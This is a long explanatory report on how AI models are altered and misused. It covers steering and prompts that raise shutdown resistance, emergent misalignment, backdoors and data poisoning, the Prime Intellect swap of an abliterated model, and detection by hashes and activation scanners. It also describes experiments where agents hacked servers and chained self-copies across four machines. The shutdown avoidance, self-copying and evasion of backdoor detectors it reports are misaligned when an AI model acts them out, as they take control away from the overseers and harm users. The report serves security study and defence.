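| Corrigibility, no instructions | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Corrigibility, told to show it | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Corrigibility, told to avoid it | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

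Adding the survival vector roughly doubled the score even when the model had instructions to avoid such answers. An operator's instruction against self-preservation would therefore not have cancelled a vector that an intruder had put into the running program.

The vector had much less effect on written answers. GPT-4 rated a smaller Llama 2 model's replies for survival instinct on a ten-point scale. The average was 4.75 for the original model and 5.66 with the vector, but fine-tuning on survival answers raised it to 8.86. In this small test, fine-tuning on the opposite answers brought the average down to zero, and adding the vector afterwards made no difference. However, an attacker with the weights could train the model again.

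Vectors that the team calculated from the base version of Llama 2 also worked on the chat version, so the difference between answers for and against survival was probably present in the model before post-training. This is unsurprising because the model was trained on human writing, in which nearly everyone prefers to stay alive.

### Later work on steering

Steering is less reliable than averages suggest. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), citing earlier work by Tan and colleagues, reports that vectors made in this way push behaviour in the wrong direction on 30% to 50% of inputs. An attacker who added a survival vector would therefore sometimes make the model more willing to accept shutdown.

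In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) tried to use steering as a defence. A very small Qwen model had to choose between accepting a shutdown and leaving a process running. Davaripour's program first detected whether a prompt concerned shutdown, then looked for the weakest steering that would change a choice to keep running into a choice to stop. He tested it on 96 shutdown scenarios, each shown with the answers in both orders. The program changed the model's choice in only two scenarios, and in only one of the two orders each time. It didn't change choices in unrelated tasks. Davaripour warns against inferring a motive from the model's preference for continuing, and a preference that depends on the order of the options would be weak evidence of one.

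A newer version of the method makes persona vectors, which represent character traits. The process can start with just a plain-language description of a trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A developer can then watch for the trait during use or subtract its vector. The developer can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which reduces how much the training builds the trait into the weights. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this last use with vectors for flattery and for making things up. The technique still changed the models' refusal behaviour, by an amount that depended on the trait. An attacker can use the same vectors with the sign reversed, but would face similar side effects.

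An attacker might not bother with steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of changing the behaviour of two Gemma models, including instructions and fine-tuning. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than a well-written instruction also did more damage to the model's other abilities. An attacker can increase the strength of steering further, but the damage generally grows with it.

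### A sentence at the end of the prompt

Adding instructions to the prompt is the simplest way to make a model give answers that favour its own survival. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) adds a short piece of text to the end of each prompt and changes nothing else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different goals give an agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Hoscilowicz used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios designed to draw out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying, escaping monitoring and deceiving people.

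One addition prioritised finishing the task without interruption and encouraged the model to keep its ability to act. The other required openness and obedience to people who override the model, and ruled out behaviour such as resisting shutdown. He tried both on six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3: two sizes, each as a base model, an assistant ("Instruct") and a model that reasons at length before answering ("Thinking"). GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the behaviour being tested.

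| Qwen3 version | Told to protect its ability to act | Told to accept control | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| 4 billion weights, Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4 billion weights, Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30 billion weights, base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 30 billion weights, Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
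| 30 billion weights, Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

The gaps are very large, and larger in the assistant and reasoning versions than in the base models. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, and that skill applies equally to harmful and good ones. The larger assistant refused 12.68% of the prompts that encouraged it to protect itself, so its safety training provided only a little resistance.

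The smaller differences deserve less attention. The assistants' percentages are consistent with a total of 71 scored answers, so 4.23% is three answers and 2.82% is two. Hoscilowicz notes that the larger assistant did better than the smaller one under the safe instruction, but it did so by only one answer. He also cautions against reading much into gaps of a few points. The study compares the two additions only with each other, so it does not show how the models would have answered with neither.

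Hoscilowicz argues that steerability makes a model both safe and insecure. Safety requires what he calls authorised steerability, meaning that the people responsible for a model can reliably make it stop, refuse or accept correction, while security requires low unauthorised steerability, meaning that an attacker can't easily push it the other way. Attackers have the same access to a released model as the people responsible for it. If a firm can cut its coding assistant's shutdown avoidance to almost nothing with one sentence, an intruder who can edit that sentence can probably raise it to 80%.

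A developer could try to avoid the conflict by making the model ignore instructions about survival, but then nobody could correct it if its training had gone wrong. Hoscilowicz concludes that the only widely used way to keep control with the right people is to keep the weights private, and even this does not stop attacks through prompts. He also suggests that if released models became far more capable and remained this easy to steer, the main danger might be large-scale misuse by people rather than models escaping control.

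### Incoherent and weakened models

Many of these alterations damage the model. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, by 23 percentage points for Ministral 3 and 26.5 for the smallest Qwen. Ministral 3, which became the most misaligned, also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. Some of its apparent misalignment may therefore be lost ability, since a wrong answer can look like a dishonest one. The team left incoherent answers out of its misalignment scores, so the scores for badly damaged models reflect a smaller share of their answers.

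Strong steering causes similar problems. Panickssery and colleagues kept their vectors fairly weak because both GPT-4 and human readers rated the writing as worse with stronger ones. The researcher who trained the power-seeking Qwen model also extracted a steering vector from it and added it to the original model. At normal strength, the vector had almost no effect. At five times that strength, an answer might begin with a benevolent ruler's concern for the people and then drift into advice on propaganda.

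Damage of this kind matters more for an altered model that has to carry out a long plan than for a chatbot that occasionally insults someone. Suppose that a model makes a mistake in one step out of ten and that the mistakes are independent. It then has about a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without one. An attacker needs a model that is both hostile and competent, and these methods often increase one at the expense of the other. But the damage is not inevitable. Researchers at Imperial College London, who trained models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, got malicious answers about 40% of the time from models that were more coherent than Betley's. An attacker who uses instructions to make a model hostile, instead of retraining it, does no damage to the weights.

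### Has anyone installed a drive?

If someone had installed a drive for self-preservation in the firm's coding assistant, it should show in three ways. The assistant would protect itself during unrelated tasks, such as fixing a payments program or writing a manual. The tendency would survive some further training on ordinary work, because one that fades after a few examples of good behaviour is more like a superficial habit than a drive. And the assistant would act on the drive when it had the means, for example by disabling a shutdown command. Testers would also need to compare the assistant with the original model, since some unmodified models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms to finish a task.

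| Study | Same aim in unrelated situations | Survival under later training | Action rather than talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Hostility on many subjects, with no single aim | Weak: OpenAI reversed the effect with more training | Only the insecure code it learned to write |
| Domingues and colleagues | Broad changes in most models, in different mixtures | No test | Talk |
| Rao and colleagues | Misaligned answers to eight general questions | Mixed | Talk |
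| Power-seeking Qwen model | Yes, in five kinds of scenario | No test | Talk |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Only questions about survival | Nothing in the weights to survive | Talk |
| Hoscilowicz | Yes, while the added text is there | Nothing in the weights to survive | Talk |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Yes, for some harmless preferences | Partial | Cheating in coding tasks, which the training rewarded |

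On the first test, emergent misalignment is broad but inconsistent. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the altered models are "not coherent" and respond sometimes nicely and sometimes maliciously. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of altered models that had identical rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. A model that praises dictators in one answer and gives sound advice in the next does not seem to be pursuing a goal. The power-seeking Qwen model comes closer, because it kept returning to the same theme, and so does the model that went from harmless tricks to evading shutdown.

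The evidence on later training is confusing. When Rao and colleagues retrained a misaligned Qwen model on good financial advice, about 40 examples seemed enough to realign it and to protect it against a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They concluded that the phenomenon is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. Nadaf found that three ways of editing the finished weights failed to remove the misaligned tendency. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method that blocked misalignment during training worked at first, but misalignment came back as the training on bad examples continued. An attacker can always continue the training, whether or not someone else could later undo the result.

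Almost everything fails the third test. Davaripour says that his experiment measured a preference between two answers and that no system was shut down. InstrumentalEval counts an answer that proposes copying the model to another machine, though no such machine is involved. Answers like these may predict what a model would do with real tools, or they may only continue a familiar kind of story about AI. Hoscilowicz does not infer drives from them because many internal mechanisms could produce the same text.

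Khursheed and colleagues come nearest to a full test, although they were studying something else. They trained gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025, to follow a written constitution. It included rules against harm, lying and cheating on tests, along with two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America. The training used invented documents about the rules, then example answers, then rewards. Afterwards, on new questions with no reminder in the prompt, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did. Versions whose constitution gave a reason for its rules also cited that reason when asked.

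The team then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 rounds of this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the models with a constitution to 60%. After 120 rounds, there was little difference. The models with a constitution had evidently kept their rules but now found reasons not to apply them. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original did this before only 34% of its harmful answers.

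Further training also often weakened the models' preference for America, even though nobody was rewarding them for disliking it. But some of what they had learned lasted. After the team rewarded cheating in coding tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated less than the original model on simple written tasks.

A hostile preference might survive in the same patchy way. An attacker could presumably write a constitution to make a model value staying switched on instead of cheese, but this would take far more work than abliteration, and he would not know how much of the preference the next owner's fine-tuning would remove. None of these studies has put a model with such a preference in charge of real tools, given it unrelated work and then tried to turn it off.

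## Altered copies that act against the people who use them

People can run an altered model without knowing it has been altered. An attacker who wants to harm a software firm through its coding assistant has to get an altered copy to the firm and keep the change hidden, because the firm will stop using the assistant if its work doesn't look normal.

### How an altered copy reaches its users

The simplest method is to upload a tampered copy under a name that people trust. PrivacySavvy's *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Delivers Malware, Gets 244K Downloads in Hours* describes a Hugging Face page that imitated an OpenAI privacy tool. The danger came from malware in the download rather than from a model's behaviour, but the number of downloads suggests that a familiar name is enough to persuade many people.

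Someone who broke into Hugging Face itself could do more damage by replacing the genuine files. After AI agents broke into its servers in July, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that they had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no evidence of tampering with public models.

The copy may also pass through several people before the firm downloads it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that released models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in different countries. Any of these people could train in a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. It would then be hard to work out who was responsible.

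An attacker can plant a backdoor without altering the weights directly, by putting poisoned text where a developer is likely to collect training data. The developer then unknowingly trains the hidden behaviour into the model, so every copy has it from the start.

Customers of a hosted service never handle the weights, so they depend on the company to run the model it advertises. This can go wrong, as it did with the substitution at Prime Intellect.

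### The Prime Intellect swap

At 01:24 UTC on 8 November 2026, the intruder replaced one of the company's running copies of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the public abliterated version. The altered copy answered customers for just over 53 hours, until 06:35 on 10 November. The intruder did not change the surrounding software settings.

Prime Intellect later tested the substitute on three standard sets of harmful prompts. The original had refused 600 of the 653 prompts, and the substitute refused 3. On HarmBench, one of the three sets, refusals fell from 198 out of 240 to none.

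The two capability tests that showed no change were GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules. The company published no scores, so there may have been a small loss. Since abliteration can damage reasoning on hard problems, a wider set of tests might have shown a difference.

The public learned of the swap through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies. According to *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), OpenRouter blamed "an attacker with administrative access" in an email to the affected customers, and one of them posted it online. Prime Intellect published its own notice on 19 November, nine days after the swap ended, without explaining how the attacker got in or how many requests the substitute had answered.

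The swap removed refusals, but nothing Prime Intellect reported suggests that it gave the model a new goal. The customers most at risk were those who relied on the model to decline certain requests, such as a company running a homework helper for children. Prime Intellect advised these customers to review the answers they had received.

The intruder had also put a program between the customers and the model. Prime Intellect recovered every version of this program, examined the disks and memory of the machines involved, and found nothing that read or copied customers' requests. These are the company's own findings, and the investigation was still open. The company did not report checking the substitute model for hidden triggers, and the attacker's motive is unknown. Someone with the same access could presumably have installed a model with a backdoor instead, and the refusal tests might have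 missed it.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

An attacker could train the coding assistant to leave a security hole when a certain bank's name appears in the file and to write sound code otherwise. The firm might hope that further safety training would remove this behaviour. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this works by planting backdoors in language models and then applying the safety training of the time.

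The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, training with rewards based on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, note that adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger better.

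Ordinary training has little effect on a backdoor if none of the examples contains the trigger, here the bank's name. The assistant already answers those examples well, so the training has almost nothing to correct. Adversarial training does push the model to change, but the developers have to guess the trigger. The model may learn to behave well on their guesses while still responding to the real trigger.

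More recent methods do better in some tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which a form of adversarial training aimed at the model's internal activity was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown. Hubinger's result still matters because it showed that a model can appear well behaved after safety training and yet keep a behaviour that the training should have removed.

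The result does not show that the models were protecting an aim. The researchers chose both the trigger and the response, and a model can produce a fixed response to a cue without pursuing an aim the rest of the time.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker who poisons training data controls only a tiny part of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their percentage of the data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which would make large models much harder to poison than small ones.

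Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. In these documents, gibberish followed a trigger phrase, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

To measure success, the team used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens, where $p_i$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it,

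$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker needed to supply 0.1% of the largest model's data, that would take about 155,000 documents of the same length.

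Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text to learn the backdoor. Extra clean text does little to prevent this, probably because the trigger never appears in it. But training on clean text afterward can weaken a backdoor. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

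The team also poisoned the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight Llama model so that it complied with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. A criminal might have more use for such a model than for one that writes gibberish. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

These results don't show that 250 documents could make a leading model sabotage its users' work. The largest model the team trained from scratch had 13 billion weights, and Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. A model would have to learn much more to sabotage a long programming job than to produce gibberish. An attacker would also need to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training might weaken whatever the model had learned.

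### Why behavioural tests can miss a trigger

A customer could have exposed the swap at Prime Intellect with three random prompts from JailbreakBench, another of the three sets. The original model refused 98% of the prompts in that set. If its responses to different prompts are independent, the chance that it would comply with three in a row is $0.02^3$, or 8 in a million, so three full answers would have been good reason to suspect a change. Capability tests alone would not have revealed it, so a company that checks a model regularly should test both capabilities and refusals.

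A backdoored model can look safe in an ordinary refusal test. The Llama model that Souly and colleagues poisoned still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent. To expose the backdoor, a tester would have to include the trigger. A trigger of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion sequences, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take almost 4,000 years.

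Testers can find a backdoor more easily if phrases other than its trigger also set it off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful responses in its backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But phrases that resembled the Llama model's trigger mostly didn't work. How closely a phrase must match the trigger seems to depend on how the attacker trained the model, so testers can't count on finding the trigger by accident.

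Testers may also find a trigger that nobody planted. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more vulnerable code when prompts mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Someone could have planted this behaviour, but it could also be a side effect of training the model to avoid those topics. A firm that used the code would be exposed to the same flaws in either case.

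### Looking for backdoors inside the model

Several methods published in 2026 try to find a backdoor without guessing its trigger. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. It tries to draw out fragments of the poisoned examples, finds phrases that recur in them, and checks which ones affect the model most. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it recovered a working trigger from most of six models backdoored to write insecure code. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoored model of their own, they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

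Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a new prompt $x$ and add up the differences across the network's layers:

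$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the activity at layer $l$. A high score means the suspect model does something the clean model did not learn to imitate.

One of their test models answered obsessive Harry Potter fans with a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity, prompts that set off this behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 3.7. For a reconstruction of one of Hubinger's backdoors, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to come across near misses, so the smaller figures better reflect how hard the inspector's task is in practice.

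The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by score, and groups related to the hidden behaviour ranked much higher than they would by chance. But the researchers had deliberately added a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain something similar. That assumption is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

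It may be possible to find a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined only the weights of two small models and identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker knew about the method and trained the model to defeat it, the method succeeded in none of 16 cases, and the backdoors still worked. By contrast, Haselhorst and colleagues found that one obvious attempt to evade their method also weakened the backdoor, though a more inventive attacker might do better.

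An operator can also watch a model's internal activity while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which a simple detector distinguished backdoored models that were about to misbehave from the same models behaving normally. When it compared one case of each, it ranked the pair correctly more than 99% of the time. But the models were laboratory examples, and an attacker who knew about the detector might be able to train a model to avoid it.

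An operator who can detect a trigger may not know how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some patterns of internal activity reliably indicated the trigger, but removing them rarely stopped the switch, while removing certain other patterns did. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers of this kind largely use the parts of the network that normally control the output language. If other backdoors work similarly, an operator may not be able to remove one without damaging abilities the model needs.

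### Checking files and hosted services

A firm that downloads a model can check that it has the right file without knowing how the model behaves. It computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the whole file, and compares it with the hash the developer published. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The security site infosecge observed that, without such a check or a digital signature, casual users had no easy way to recognise the fake OpenAI page.

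A hash is useful only if it comes from a trustworthy source, since someone who uploads a fake model can publish a matching hash beside it. To address this, the developer can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the corresponding public key. An attacker can't forge the signature without stealing the secret key, but users still need to know which public key belongs to the developer.

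A valid signature proves only that the file is the one the developer signed. If poisoned data gave the model a backdoor during training, the developer will have signed the backdoor too. Hashes are also less useful for the thousands of compressed copies on Hugging Face. Compression changes the file, so neither a harmless compressed copy nor a tampered one will match the original's hash. A cautious firm could download the signed original and compress it itself.

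A customer of a hosted service has no file to check, but the company running the service can hash the weights it loads. Ideally it would do this from a separate system, because an intruder with administrative access might otherwise falsify the result. This check would detect a backdoored substitute as well as an abliterated one.

Services that pass requests between customers and model providers add another place where someone could interfere. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes research on these services. The researchers concluded that customers cannot fully prove where a model's instruction to use a tool came from unless the provider helps. They proposed that providers sign their responses so that customers could detect changes made along the way. Signing alone would not have exposed the swap at Prime Intellect, because its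 servers could have kept signing answers from the wrong model.

Customers can test for some other kinds of intrusion. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, the security firm Dragos put unique links and passwords into about two million prompts between July and November 2026. If someone used one, Dragos knew that someone had read that prompt. OpenRouter removed three hosting companies as a result and adopted the technique to check where requests go. The technique doesn't identify which model answered a prompt.

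## From an altered model to an agent that runs and copies itself

An altered model does nothing until something runs it. If an attacker wants his copy of the coding assistant to act against people without his help, he has to run it as an agent, in a loop with tools, and give it a goal that persists from one step to the next. He also needs computers powerful enough to run the model, and either the money to rent them or a way to break into someone else's. To outlast its first machine, the agent has to copy itself to others, and the copies have to keep working after defenders start looking for them.

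### A loop and a goal

The loop already existed in 2023 in Auto-GPT, an early scaffold that needed only a goal from its user. One user turned it into ChaosGPT and, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, told it to "destroy humanity," "establish global dominance" and "attain immortality". The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, so its hostility came from its instructions, not from altered weights.

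ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapon available and settled on the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear bomb. It also tried to recruit another GPT-3.5 agent. According to Futurism, the second agent replied that it stood for peace, and ChaosGPT failed to persuade it to ignore its programming. When Vice wrote about the experiment, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

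The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed ChaosGPT's failure to the weakness of agents at the time, which planned badly and repeated their own mistakes, and to its lack of any means to operate a weapon. It could search and post online, but neither ability would bring anyone close to a nuclear bomb. ChaosGPT also had no computer of its own, so OpenAI could have ended the project by closing one account.

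### Longer jobs

Agents have become much better at long tasks since then. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the British government, models now succeed more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that the length of task agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months, or grows about eightfold in a year.

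The models that do best in such tests are usually hosted, so an attacker can't alter their weights. The attacker has to wait for a released model to catch up, and several groups have measured how long that takes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had launched four months earlier.

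AISI also ran a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. Trouble following a long plan would be the worse weakness for an agent that had to keep itself running.

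Together these tests put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best released models had trailed the best hosted ones in general ability by an average of four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, of a six-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability.

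The lag may not stay that short. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether released models will match the large jumps that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart later tested how well Kimi K3 could attack software, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of the work.

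### Computing power

The size of a model's file determines much of what an attacker needs. A model with $N$ weights, each stored in $b$ bits, takes up

$$\text{size in bytes} = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

People who run models at home often compress them to 4 bits per weight. At that precision, a model with 120 billion weights takes 60 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes 500, though real files are usually somewhat larger.

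To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all the weights in the fast memory of its graphics chips (GPUs), with some room left for the text it is working on. The data-centre chips that Air and colleagues used have 80 gigabytes each, so one can hold the 120-billion-weight model with 20 gigabytes to spare. The trillion-weight model needs at least seven, so it would probably run on a server with eight. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each word, which saves computation, but the machine still has to keep the rest in memory.

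Smaller models run on more ordinary equipment. A model with 27 billion weights takes 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for such cards match or beat the best models of a year earlier.

Two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman, tried to go smaller still. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) reports that a model with 9 billion weights got AI software running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. They were interested in cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes, and in one experiment they ran a small model across 15 Android TV boxes, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). An agent running on such devices would be slow, and Zhou and Freeman think the number of copies might take days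 to double.

### Money or access

An attacker can rent the hardware. Air and colleagues give cloud prices of $1 to $2 an hour for one older data-centre chip, which is enough for the 27-billion-weight model, and $5 to $8 an hour for two newer ones. At those prices, a month on the older chip would cost roughly $720 to $1,440, and a month on eight of the newer chips, enough for a trillion-weight model, would cost about $14,000 to $23,000.

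An ordinary criminal could therefore afford to run one agent, but could afford a thousand only if the agents made enough money to cover their own costs. Renting also creates an account that the cloud company can close and a payment that the police may be able to trace.

Running a model on other people's machines avoids paying for computing power. In January 2026, the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys published *Silent Brothers*, a survey of computers running Ollama, a popular program for using released models at home. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Scans over 293 days found 175,108 machines open in this way, in 130 countries.

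An attacker could depend on far fewer machines. Of all the machines found, 36% appeared in the scans only once, while about 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of the observations. A group of 5,000 were highly capable and had an average uptime of 87%. Almost half of all the machines listed tool use among their models' capabilities, and at least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore safety rules.

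An attacker could send work to these machines and leave their owners to pay for the electricity, but he couldn't necessarily put his own model on them, because a machine that answers strangers' questions may not let them install files. Most of the machines were running small models. The most common size, on 26% of them, was 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the compressed formats were 4-bit. A model of that size in a 4-bit format takes 4 to 7 gigabytes. The survey suggests these machines have plenty of room for small, unreliable agents. It counted models and didn't measure spare memory, so it provides little evidence about room for strong agents and can't show how many of the machines could hold 60 gigabytes.

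The other route is to break into computers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each cost roughly $1,000, about as much as renting one chip for a month. But a browser attack usually gives access to someone's laptop, and few laptops can run a large model.

### What the copying experiments tested

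Several groups have tested whether an agent can set up a working copy of a model on another computer. The help they gave the agent is as important for interpreting the results as the agent's success rate.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave each agent ten attempts to copy itself. Agents with more capable models generally succeeded more often. Air and colleagues report that an agent using a 32-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time, but it already had direct access to the target machine, so it had to install and start the copy but did not have to break in.

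AISI's RepliBench, also from 2025, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new computers, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 task groups, where a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. This standard is generous, because an agent with a 7% chance on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time.

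Models' scores on RepliBench, AISI's test of replication skills, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Because RepliBench tests each step separately, these scores overstate the chance of completing them all. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI reported no case of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

Air and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety group Palisade Research, combined the steps in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a particular server, copy a model and its surrounding software there, and start the copy. The agent had standard tools, the target's address and the model's files. It had to discover and exploit the server's security flaw, find a password, and work out how to move and install everything.

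| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success when it didn't refuse | Success over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
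| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The last two columns roughly show what an attacker would gain by removing a model's refusals. The largest Qwen model's success rate might rise from 7% to 19%, if the editing didn't damage its ability to reason through the task. Air and colleagues could often avoid the refusals just by describing the task differently.

The hosted models in the table have no access to their own weights, so they copied the largest Qwen model instead. Their results show how well an agent can copy a model, and released models may soon do it as well. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so a released model would reach its level between June and September if the lag is four to seven months.

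### From one copy to a chain

To test whether copies could make further copies, Air and colleagues started the 27-billion-weight Qwen model on a machine in Canada with one prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy reached a fourth machine in India. Each target had a different flaw, and no person intervened. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it.

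Each copy passed the goal to the next as text, in the original prompt. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the address named in the prompt led to the next target, so the agents didn't have to search the internet for a vulnerable computer with a powerful enough chip. Air and colleagues consider finding such a computer the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

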